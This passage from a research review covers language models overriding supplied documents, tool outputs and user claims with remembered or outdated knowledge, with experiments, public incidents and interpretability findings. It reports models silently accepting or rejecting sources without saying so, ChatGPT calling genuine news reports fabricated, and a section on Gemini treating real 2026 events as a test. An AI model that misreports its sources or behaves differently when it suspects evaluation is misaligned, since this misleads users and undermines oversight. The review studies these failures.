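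The models in this test answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so the false sentence often contradicted a memory that was weak or already wrong. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* by keeping only questions that all five of their models reliably answered without a document. The remaining 86 were advanced questions in health, psychology and economics. For each one, a model wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting a plausible wrong answer. The five models still adopted the article's answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often, while Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

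Luo and colleagues also checked whether the short justification with each answer mentioned the conflict. Only about a third did, across their own questions and two older test sets. Answers whose justifications mentioned the conflict were much more likely to be the ones the model remembered, so the models disclosed at least some of their overrides. The more common failure was to accept the false article without comment.

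A model may also have to weigh a document against what the user has asserted. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models multiple-choice questions on common sense and school mathematics, along with statements attributed to the user, to a document or to both. When a model knew the right answer and a document asserted a wrong one, it kept the right answer 31% of the time on average, compared with 41% when the user asserted a wrong one. According to a statistical model of the answers, the language models gave documents more weight than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set (72%).

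The templates held the wording fairly constant, so the label "document" by itself seems to have made models more likely to defer. The difference almost disappeared when the statements were more natural and tied to the question. Users may not benefit much from the label, since real documents are usually more natural than a template.

The 31% is far above the 1% or 2% rate at which the leading models departed from a lone false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's test. Many of the 27 models were smaller or older, which may explain part of this. The questions also differ, because a model can find an error in a document's answer to a school mathematics problem by solving the problem itself, but it can't work out who directed a film.

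Overrides are rarer still when the task is to write out the supplied facts. Kochelka and colleagues found that false facts lowered faithfulness scores by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, and even that may overstate the effect of memory. Facts about invented people and places lowered the scores by 0.03, although the models had no memories of them that could conflict. That leaves about 0.02 for the contradiction itself, and the rest may just reflect the difficulty of writing about unusual facts. Telling the models to treat every supplied fact as authoritative changed the average score by about 0.01 and left nearly half of the outputs unchanged.

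These scores came from the judge Kimi K3. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the drop was 0.18, more than three times as large. Kochelka and colleagues trust Kimi more because it agreed better with human raters. On 108 outputs not used to tune the judge's instructions, Kimi's score matched the human score exactly 71% of the time, and DeepSeek's did 48% of the time. If they had used only DeepSeek, they would have reported a clear tendency to override that came largely from the judge.

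### Correct tool results that models ignore

Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 after a tool had incorrectly returned 492. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked instead for cases where the tool is right and the model ignores it.

Researchers studied open models trained to solve mathematics problems by writing short Python programs, running them and reasoning about the output. One problem asks for the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9. The program returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by its own reasoning.

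Xu and colleagues used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions. Among those with wrong final answers, 40% to 60% contained a contradiction between the solving model's reasoning and a tool's output, and in over half of these contradictions the model followed its own reasoning. They label an error "Tool Ignored" when the tool's output was correct and the model got the problem wrong by disregarding it. Such cases made up at least 15% of the errors in every combination of four models and four test sets.

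The 15% is a share of errors, so for a model that solves 80% of the problems, it comes to 3% of all answers. Making the model accept every result would be wrong, because the model writes the program itself, and a program can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. A model that rejects such a result is behaving sensibly. Still, the figure shows that a model can have correct, relevant output from a tool in front of it and give a different answer. The conflict experiment, which starts from what a model remembers, would not predict these overrides.

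### What raises or lowers the rate

There is good evidence that how well a model knows a fact affects whether it overrides a source, though the effect depends on the situation. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views to sort the questions by how well known their subjects are. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 had given its own answer, it switched to the false one for 95% of the obscure subjects and 72% of the famous ones. GPT-5.5's rates were almost identical, while Llama 4 Maverick's were 85% and 54%. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched about as often for famous subjects as for obscure ones. When the false sentence stood alone, fame made little difference to any model except Llama.

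When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its remembered answer and one contradicting it, the model kept that answer about 65% of the time overall and 80% of the time for the most popular subjects. In *Memory vs. Context?*, only 17 of the 31 models kept the true capital more often for frequently mentioned countries, and the largest model, Qwen3-32B, was not among them. Qwen3 was trained on about 120 times as much text as Pythia, so it may have learned the capitals of rarely mentioned countries as well as those of frequently mentioned ones.

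Models also resist implausible claims more than plausible ones. When Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer that was a number or date with a name, their model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. Some of the false sentences that Llama 4 Maverick rejected were absurd, including one that named an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. In Kochelka and colleagues' test, Llama 4 Scout rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the Czech singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born.

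When a model is used to check records, the errors it is most likely to replace include glaring ones that a human reader would have caught. This is partly offset because models also mention a conflict more often when the claim is implausible. When Luo and colleagues gave models realistic tasks based on false documents, the models flagged the least plausible claims in nearly all replies and the most plausible in about a quarter.

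Strong evidence shows that the wording of the prompt has a large effect on whether a model follows a document. Telling GPT-5.5 to use its own knowledge instead of the document cut the share of replies that followed the document from 100% to 6%, with the same questions and false sentences. Wording can matter even when it doesn't name a source. In *Memory vs. Context?*, changing a direct question about a country's capital to an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course" shifted Qwen3-14B's rate of remembered answers by 95 points.

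Phrasing also affects whether models accept a false claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) presented 16 models with false claims in 19 styles. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language and appeals to authority persuaded models more than average. Hedged claims and reports of someone else's belief persuaded them less. The claims were written as statements by users, so the results may not fully apply to documents. If they do, a model would be more likely to override a hedged report than a confident one, even when the hedged report is more careful.

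Studies disagree about how the order of passages affects a model's answer. When Xie and colleagues supplied one passage supporting the model's remembered answer and one contradicting it, ChatGPT slightly favoured whichever came first, and the order made almost no difference to GPT-4. PaLM2 strongly favoured the later passage, keeping its remembered answer 39% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72% when it came last. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models consistently preferred earlier evidence, but they studied passages that contradict each other rather than the model's memory. Document order probably affects many models, but nobody can predict the direction without testing the particular model.

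The number of documents has a clearer effect. ChatGPT kept its remembered answer 43% of the time when the passages were evenly split for and against it, and 30% of the time when one supported it and two contradicted it. GPT-4's rate fell from 65% to 50%, which still shows a strong pull towards memory, since two of the three passages contradicted the remembered answer.

In several experiments, larger models override the source more often. Longpre and colleagues' ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% on familiar questions as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. In *Memory vs. Context?*, larger models gave the remembered answer more often for all six kinds of fact, and Du and colleagues found the same trend in the Llama and Gemma families. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) also reports more overrides in larger models, but it counts any reply in which the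 old answer keeps a probability above 5% as an override.

Larger models have memorised more facts, which explains part of this trend. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any of the test books, so they had no memorised answer to keep. Size also doesn't predict behaviour across model families. Du and colleagues found that Qwen3's chat models followed users' claims at about the same high rate whatever their size. In the data-to-text test, the larger models were more faithful.

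The effect of *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is just as unsettled. Du and colleagues found that it mostly made models less likely to follow a claim in the prompt, though Qwen3-8B was a notable exception. *Memory vs. Context?* compared models before and after post-training. In the Qwen3 family, the rate of remembered answers fell by 13 points on average. In Mistral's Ministral-3, it rose by 21 points in the version trained to follow instructions and fell by 5 in the version trained to reason.

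Training a model specifically to answer from documents has a more predictable effect. Longpre and colleagues found that models relied more on memory when their training passages often lacked the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) trained a model with many passages for each question instead of one, and its memorization ratio stayed below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on a set of trivia questions. Models seem to keep looking for answers in their documents if they usually found them there during training.

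## Facts that changed after training: dates, events and software versions

When a fact changes after training, the model's memory is out of date and the document is correct. Most conflict experiments test the opposite case, in which the document is false and the memory is correct.

Overrides of changed facts are probably the most damaging kind, because people supply documents largely to tell the model what has changed. Suppose a company revised five of its 100 policies last month, and its chatbot answers one question about each policy. If the chatbot ignored the documents and relied on a perfect memory of the old policies, it would get 95 answers right and the five about revised policies wrong. Someone who checked ten answers at random would find no errors 58% of the time.

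The training data may also contain thousands of pages that name a company's former chief executive, but it contains none that name a successor announced after the cutoff. A user who tries to confirm the old name may find the same pages. This makes the error more plausible than an invented name.

### Why knowledge can end before the stated cutoff

A model's knowledge of a subject may effectively stop years before its stated cutoff. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, call this earlier date the *effective cutoff*. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well models predicted each version. Their measure was *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of *N* tokens *w*, it is

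$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

The effective cutoff is the month whose versions have the lowest average perplexity.

The training data for RedPajamas, an open model from 2023, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model best predicted versions of Wikipedia articles from mid-2019. The data also contained large web crawls, and even a new crawl picks up many old copies of a page. Deduplication software misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Over 80% of all the Wikipedia articles in the data were versions from before 2023.

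How often a version of a document is repeated in the training data seems to affect a model's effective cutoff more than the date of the newest copy. The Pile, an older training collection, includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design, and models trained on it closely matched March 2020. A version of one of these models trained without the repeated copies had an earlier effective cutoff.

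New York Times articles gave a cleaner result. Perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the models' web data ended. A news article mostly stays as published, whereas the Wikipedia page on a football club exists in many versions, most of them old. The gap may therefore be widest on pages that people keep revising, where changing facts also tend to appear.

Perplexity measures how familiar the wording is, so a model might know about a change in 2022 and still find the 2019 text easier to predict. These models are also old, and developers may have improved their filtering since. A single cutoff date still oversimplifies what a model knows. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, notes that Nemotron 3 Ultra's pre-training data ends in September 2025 and its post-training data in May 2026.

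### Functions that no longer exist

Software shows the problem clearly because code that relies on an outdated fact may fail to run. Programmers use libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. Maintainers regularly rename these functions or *deprecate* them, which means discouraging their use and possibly removing them later. A model that learned an old version of a library needs the new documentation and has to follow it.

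Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, created such conflicts artificially for three small Llama 3 models from Meta. They had each model solve standard Python exercises and recorded which functions and operators it used. They then repeated each exercise with an invented notice that Python had removed one of those functions or operators. Some notices offered a replacement, such as "new_sorted", which works identically to "sorted". The table gives the share of programs that kept the old function or operator and used no replacement.

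| Model size (parameters) | Function removed | Function removed, replacement offered | Operator removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 95% | 83% | 95% |
| 3 billion | 84% | 76% | 92% |
| 8 billion | 83% | 52% | 89% |

Offering a replacement helped less than it appears from the table. Another 14% of the largest model's programs contained both the old and new functions. The share that dropped the old function rose from 17% to 34%, but the share that dropped it and passed the tests rose only from 14% to 19%.

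Most of the programs that ignored the notice passed the exercise's ordinary tests, because the function still exists in real Python. If the notice had been true, those programs would have failed for anyone running the new version, but a developer who tested them on an old installation would have seen nothing wrong.

The notices were false, however, and a model that knows Python well has some reason to doubt them, just as few programmers would believe that Python had dropped one of its basic operators. Bae and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on memory, which fits their results for questions about capitals and Olympic winners but not for code. In the code tests, 17% of the largest model's programs avoided a removed function, compared with 5% of the smallest model's.

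They also tested whether a conflict is detectable from a model's internal activity. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that computes a probability from the activity *h* at one layer of the network:

$$P(y \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

Here *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Probes trained and tested on code reached 100% accuracy in the later layers. Half of the code examples contained a conflict and half did not, so the probes may have learned to recognize an odd notice without predicting whether the model would follow it.

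Probes trained on the factual questions and then tested on code mostly scored around 50%, no better than guessing. The best result, 80.65%, came from one of the largest model's 32 layers, while one layer of the middle-sized model gave 28%, worse than guessing. These results give little support for a general-purpose conflict detector, at least for models of this size.

*Steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes, had weak effects. Bae and colleagues took the average difference in activity between prompts with and without a conflict, kept the part that lay along the probe's weights, and added it to the model's activity or subtracted it. In the largest model, steering towards the notice succeeded in only 6% to 11% of cases where the model had not already followed it. Steering towards memory succeeded in 20% to 26%.

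Results are less extreme for real library changes. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to popular Python libraries, all released after December 2023. When the models were given only a short description of the change, 75% of their programs at least partly adopted it, and 43% of those ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%.

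Much of this failure had causes other than outdated training data. Among programs that did not adopt a change, 42% left out the updated function and 16% used the old interface. Of the 270 changes, 97 introduced new functions, so the models had no old version to fall back on. The models tested, which include GPT-4o-mini and CodeLlama, are well behind current ones, so these percentages don't measure current failure rates.

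### Public cases of rejected dates and events

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and could not persuade it that the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had training data only through 2024 and no internet connection at first. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that it dismissed repeated attempts to prove the date and suggested that Karpathy was trying to mislead it. It accepted the date once it could search. Its earlier refusals count as an override because they rejected information Karpathy had supplied in its context, though the model did so openly.

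On January 3, 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Fortune, 2026). That morning, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why this had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's reply, "That didn't happen". The search service Perplexity also denied the event, while Claude and Gemini handled the question correctly. This was the best-known case of 2026 in which chatbots got a recent event wrong, but they were not overriding a document they had been given.

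Wired blamed the knowledge cutoff for ChatGPT's wrong answer about the capture, but CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) more plausibly attributes it to a failure to search. Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the first answer probably came from not searching. The user's question assumed the capture, but the model had no report of it to follow or reject when it first answered.

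The blog post *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite) reproduces a long exchange from April 2026 in which ChatGPT insisted that Maduro was still in power and asked for the text of an article. The blogger pasted in a BBC report, and ChatGPT called it "fabricated or corrupted". Its evidence included missing spaces in the byline and a stray "ADVERTISEMENT", both of which probably came from copying a web page. It then rejected an Associated Press story and an extract from a presidential speech.

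ChatGPT argued that such a large event would have been reported all over the world. Its training data presumably ended too early to include those reports, and ChatGPT treated their absence as evidence against the articles. Some doubt was reasonable, since anyone can forge a BBC report. But ChatGPT declared the story false instead of saying that it couldn't confirm it.

A model can also reject a fact in a text it is only supposed to edit. In *ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out*, the blogger Abe Gurko describes asking ChatGPT to edit an essay that mentioned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. ChatGPT insisted that Eric Adams was still mayor. Gurko could see the disagreement and reject the change.

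Two summaries of Wired's article say the capture was invented, although Wired reported it as real. The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* describes it as "a fabricated scenario" that Wired made up for its test, and *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (msinformationtech, 2026) calls it a "fictional event". Both summaries look machine-written, though a careless person could have made the same mistake. If a model wrote them, they are especially misleading silent overrides, because they turn an article about chatbots denying a real event into one about chatbots spotting a fake.

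### When a model takes the present for a test

A model may accept a date in its answer but treat it as doubtful in its written reasoning. In a developer-forum post from April 2025, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reported that the model had attributed dates from 2025 to a probable fault in the computer's clock. The user learned this only by reading the reasoning.

*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes stronger examples from Gemini 3 Pro. When asked who leads the US Department of War, the model found news from 2026 and wrote in its reasoning, "That screams alternate reality or satire to me," but still gave the right name. When asked about another recent event, it decided that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that somebody was testing it. The prompt gave the date as February 12, 2026, which the model took as further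 evidence of a test.

This matters for *evaluations*, in which developers put a model in a realistic situation to see how it behaves. One might give the model a simulated company's files and check whether it leaks them. If the model decides the company is fictional because the files are dated after its training cutoff, its behaviour may reveal little about what it would do with files it took to be real. At a real company, the model may mistake a genuine instruction for an exercise and act as if its actions had no consequences.

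Some readers of the LessWrong post joked that this would make models safer, since a model that always suspects a test will always behave. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, a post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, challenges the assumption that models behave better when observed. Even if suspicion did improve behaviour, the improvement could disappear once the model ran a search and concluded that the date was real.

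False suspicion also makes it harder to measure whether models recognize tests. Drew reports in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They’re Being Tested* that models are getting better at recognizing them. But a model that writes "I'm being tested" during an evaluation may write the same thing during ordinary work, as Gemini 3 Pro did. Researchers need to count such remarks in real work too, or they will mistake general disbelief for an ability to tell tests from real work.

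The LessWrong examples are a few prompts from one user, and the final answers were nearly always reasonable. They show suspicion in the model's reasoning but not that it changed what the model did. The evidence of harm is firmer when a model has to check whether something is real. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models on detecting invented citations. Four of them, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged real papers more often when the papers were recent, by 35 to 62 percentage points. A model that monitors other systems could similarly flag a genuine record of a recent incident as fake.

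### What search and newer training have changed

Some models now have more recent training data. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists stated cutoffs from June 2024, for OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-4.1, to June 2026, for Anthropic's current models. A later cutoff removes old conflicts, but new ones accumulate as facts change after it.

Good results on fake news are only partial evidence of improvement. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did well on 30 questions based on recent false stories. A chatbot that denied every surprising event would also do well on such a test, so the test needs to include true stories.

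Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) provide the best evidence on current models in *Retrieved but Not Read*. They collected 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, such as footballers' clubs and drug labels. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, correctly answered 23% of the open questions. With search, accuracy ranged from 86% to 95% across Luna and six setups of open models. Search has removed most of these errors, at least when the model uses it.

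Many of the remaining errors occur when a model reads only the short extracts in its search results. On August 8, 2026, Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. Luna had run one search, opened none of the 18 results, and cited an outdated article on PayPal's site. The extract from that article could have named Chriss, in which case Luna did not override it.

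Across the seven setups, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Part of this difference may come from the models, because the least accurate one, Qwen3-8B, also opened the fewest pages. Citations did little to protect readers from outdated answers, because when models were asked for a source and gave an outdated answer, 27 of the 33 citations led to a page that contradicted it.

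These rates may underestimate those in ordinary conversations. Most prompts required a fixed final line that allowed the model to say it could not verify the claim. In a separate check, this requirement reduced Luna's acceptance of outdated claims by 17.5 percentage points.

To test whether models were overriding the relevant Wikipedia page or had never read it, Walters and colleagues put the page directly into the prompt and asked the models to check outdated claims about sport. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 such claims when it had to find the page itself, but none when the page was in the prompt. Gpt-oss-20b went from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Most of these two models' errors therefore came from failing to get the page into the context. Qwen3-8B improved only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so it still accepted about one outdated claim in six with the correct page in its prompt.

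## How the conflict is settled inside the network

A model can give an outdated answer even when the correct page is in its prompt, as Qwen3-8B sometimes did. To find out how the outdated answer prevails inside the network, researchers measure what each part of a small model contributes to an answer and change parts to see whether the answer changes.

### From tokens to scores

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, 24 to 36 in most of the models discussed here. At each token's position, the model keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads this state and adds to it.

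*Attention heads* move information between positions. A head gives each earlier token a weight, with the weights summing to one, and adds information from the heavily weighted tokens to the current position. This is how a number in a refund policy can reach the position where the model is writing its answer.

*Feed-forward layers* work on one position at a time and supply much of what the model learned in training. They behave roughly like a large set of stored associations:

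$$f(x) = \sum_j \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

The layer compares the current state *x* with each pattern *k*. The function σ turns the match into a strength, and the layer adds the associated content *v* in proportion to that strength. A state that represents "capital of Poland" might match patterns whose content favours "Warsaw".

After the last layer, the model compares the final state with a vector *u* for every token in its vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, called a *logit*, and a higher score means a higher probability. Because the final state is a sum, the score is also a sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

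$$\text{score}(w) = u_w \cdot x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} u_w \cdot a_h + \sum_{\text{feed-forward layers}} u_w \cdot f_\ell$$

Here *x*₀ is the starting state, and *a* and *f* are what the heads and feed-forward layers add. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a single head raises or lowers the score of a particular word.

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) uses prompts that state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. The table illustrates this conflict with invented numbers and only a few steps. A real model adds up contributions from hundreds of heads and layers.

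| Step | Warsaw's total | London's total |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers favour neither city | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A head copies "London" from the first sentence | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| A head brings "Poland", with its associations, to the final position | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| A late feed-forward layer adds a stored association | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Warsaw finishes one point ahead, which makes it *e*¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as London. If the last layer had added 0.4 to Warsaw's score instead of 1.5, London would have finished slightly ahead. When the totals are this close, a small change in the prompt can reverse the answer.

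Each row has some support from real models. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identified a head that carries the country's name to the final position. The head also does some of the recall, since its weights map some countries' names to their capitals. The false sentence may strengthen the memory it contradicts. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) found that a conflict in the context could somewhat increase activity in the feed-forward units associated with the stored fact.

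To see when one answer starts to score higher than the other, *Memory vs. Context?* used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final scoring step to the state after each layer. In every model family tested, the scores for the remembered capital and the one in the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The logit lens can miss information that earlier layers hold in a form the scoring step can't read, so the conflict may begin earlier than it appears to.

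### Heads that favour memory or the prompt

Yu and colleagues calculated the contribution of each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4b. Some heads, which they called memory heads, consistently raised the score of the remembered capital. Others, which they called in-context heads, raised the score of the capital in the prompt.

Across 62,992 combinations of country and false capital, multiplying the output of one memory head by −0.7 raised the share of answers giving the false capital from 26% to 86% and lowered the share giving the remembered one from 43% to 4%. A multiplier of zero would have switched the head off, but the negative one reversed its effect, so that it suppressed the cities it normally promotes. The experiment therefore shows that the head can control the answer, but overstates how much it normally contributes.

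This head is also linked to the strength of the memory. Before the change, the model gave the remembered capital more often for countries that appeared frequently in its training data, but afterwards this difference disappeared. Boosting an in-context head instead did not remove the difference, and it raised the share of false capitals by only 12 percentage points.

Pushing the model towards memory was harder. Strengthening the same memory head raised the share of remembered capitals only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough, because feed-forward layers also store facts.

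The head seems to have supplied knowledge about places, and was not a general switch between memory and context. The words it promoted most strongly were largely geographical. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on questions about other subjects, such as which company developed a product, the model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more invalid answers.

In these experiments, Pythia gave the remembered capital instead of the supplied one in 43% of cases, even though it is a plain text predictor that nobody has trained to report to a user. Competing contributions to a word's score can therefore produce an override without any aim to deceive. This scoring also helps explain why a model can override a document without any mention of the conflict in its output. The model outputs the word with the highest total, and nothing in that step makes it include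 the word that came second.

Finding competing heads does not rule out deception in other models, because a model trained to mislead would also choose its words by adding up scores. The timing of the features linked to deception was stronger evidence in the case of the tool that returned 492.

### Why editing one head is unreliable

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested whether each head has a fixed role, as the labels "memory head" and "in-context head" suggest. The test used Gemma-2b, a small Google model, with prompts that stated a false capital either in a single sentence or in a coherent paragraph with supporting detail. The table shows how removing each of four influential heads changed the probability of the false capital.

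| Head removed (layer, head) | False capital in one sentence | False capital in a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

With the single sentence, removing any of the four heads made the model more likely to repeat the false capital, so all four had been suppressing that answer. Two of them promoted it when the model was given the paragraph instead. Removing head 9, 3 to make the model follow its documents would therefore have the opposite effect on longer documents.

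Removing many attention heads together can also work less well than removing a few. Li and colleagues tried to restore the remembered capital when the prompt contained a false paragraph. The model initially gave the remembered capital a probability of 0.03. Removing the most effective head raised this to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. Removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten helped when removed alone.

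The likely reason is that later heads read what earlier ones have written. To show how this could happen, Li and colleagues built a simplified two-layer network that performs two tasks. One is recalling a stored fact about a subject, and the other is repeating a word that followed an earlier cue in the text. They proved that a single head in the second layer can perform both tasks and, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training can produce such a head. When a prompt calls for both tasks at once, the network gives the remembered answer if

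$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

*C*₁ and *C*₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word in the text and to the subject of the stored fact, respectively. *C*₃ and *C*₄ set how strongly it then favours the copied word and the stored answer. Attention strength appears as an exponent, so a small change in attention can reverse the result.

In this network, the second head can copy the word only because the first head has marked where the cue was. Removing the first head makes the second recall the stored fact instead of copying. Anyone who then removes the second head because it had been copying also removes the memory they wanted to restore.

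Li and colleagues tested this explanation by running the model twice. They saved the outputs of the selected heads on the first run and used them to adjust the second, so that changing one head would not alter the measurement of another. Gemma then gave the true answer despite a false paragraph 73% of the time, averaged over six kinds of fact. It did so 53% of the time when they adjusted the heads in a single run, and almost never without adjustment. They chose the heads using only questions about capitals, so this method carried over to other subjects better than Yu and colleagues' single head did.

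Searching for influential heads is still worthwhile, because a few of them can strongly affect whether a model follows its prompt. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning, using one-sentence false statements. In the untuned models, suppressing five heads that favoured the prompt lowered the rate at which the model followed the false statement by 31 to 83 percentage points. Suppressing five randomly chosen late heads had almost no effect. Suppressing five heads that favoured memory raised the rate by only 4 to 25 points, which suggests that memory reaches the answer through more routes than the prompt does.

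### Copying heads and feed-forward layers in real answers

Summarizing a correct document is very different from giving a one-word answer about a false capital. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied longer answers that Llama2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, wrote from retrieved documents. The answers came from a dataset in which people had labelled statements that contradicted the document or had no support in it.

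Sun and colleagues took the 10% of the document's tokens that each head weighted most heavily and measured how closely their content matched the model's final state as it wrote each word. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the match was closer on average for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. The heads most strongly linked to hallucination tended to be *copying heads*, whose weights make them reproduce the tokens they attend to.

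A low score could mean that the head attended to the wrong passage, or that it attended to the right one but the content was not retained in the state. Sun and colleagues concluded that the second was more common. If they are right, evidence that a model attended to the right sentence does not show that the sentence determined its answer. A reader who sees the correct line of a refund policy highlighted on an attention map could still get the wrong number from the model.

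Sun and colleagues compared the model's predictions just before and after each feed-forward layer. The late layers changed the predictions more in hallucinated answers, which the researchers took as a sign that these layers were adding too much stored knowledge.

They then disturbed the attention of the copying heads and, separately, amplified the late feed-forward layers. Each change lowered the probability of truthful answers more than the same change to other heads or layers did. This is good evidence that these parts help produce truthful answers, but weaker evidence about overrides, because a change can make a truthful answer less probable without making the remembered one more probable.

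The feed-forward measure is also ambiguous, because it records how much a layer changes the prediction but not why. Sun and colleagues found smaller changes when the model had already learned the right answer than when it hadn't and hallucinated. Some of the large changes may therefore come from hallucination rather than from strong memory overriding the document.

*ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also points to the feed-forward layers. A pilot experiment measured the share of feed-forward units that were active in each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In layers 20 to 29, that share was higher for answers labelled unfaithful. Suppressing the layers most strongly linked to unfaithful answers made those answers less probable.

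Huang and colleagues asked the model each question five times without the document, took the most common answer, and labelled it unfaithful if it conflicted with the document. The labels therefore mark wrong memories that could cause an override, rather than observed overrides, and the model might have dropped many of these memories after reading the document. The extra activity may partly reflect how the model produces wrong answers in general.

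Another of the paper's results suggests that the suppressed layers supply memories and probably also help the model use what it has read. With the document in the prompt, suppressing the layers without further training raised perplexity on the correct answer from about 7 to 47, so the model became much less likely to produce the document's answer. The paper contradicts itself on whether suppression harms answers that were already faithful. One passage reports that these answers became easier to produce, and another that they became slightly harder.

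Together, the two studies make it plausible that an override involves both a weak signal from the document and a strong one from the late feed-forward layers. Neither study shows how often each signal is the main cause.

### How training shifts the balance

The strength of these signals depends on training. *Instruction tuning* is a stage of post-training in which a model learns from example requests paired with good responses. Many of these requests include a text to work from, so one would expect this stage to make models rely more on their context.

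In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested models at successive points during instruction tuning on questions where the context contradicted the model's memory. Reliance on the context rose early in training and then fell, while scores on standard benchmarks continued to improve. A developer who watched only the benchmarks would have missed this decline.

Memorization of the test answers does not fully explain the decline, because the decline remained when the training and test examples shared no facts. A shortage of training examples that came with a context does not fully explain it either, because it also remained when the models were trained only on such examples, which made up about 30% of one dataset.

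Goyal and colleagues attribute the decline to training examples whose context repeats facts the model has already learned. Suppose the question asks for the capital of France, and the document includes the fact that it is Paris. The model can answer correctly without using the document, so training on this example does not favour using the document over recalling the fact.

A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Let the document add *c* to the score of its answer, and let memory add *m* to the score of the remembered one. With only two possible answers, the probability of the document's answer is

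$$p_{\text{agree}} = \sigma(c + m), \qquad p_{\text{conflict}} = \sigma(c - m)$$

where σ converts a score difference into a probability. If training rewards the document's answer, each step strengthens *c* in proportion to 1 − *p*, the probability still missing from that answer. With *c* = 1 and *m* = 2, the model gives the right answer a probability of 95% when the document agrees with memory and 27% when it conflicts. The conflicting document therefore strengthens reading about 15 times as much (0.73 against 0.05). It also weakens *m*, whereas the agreeing document strengthens it.

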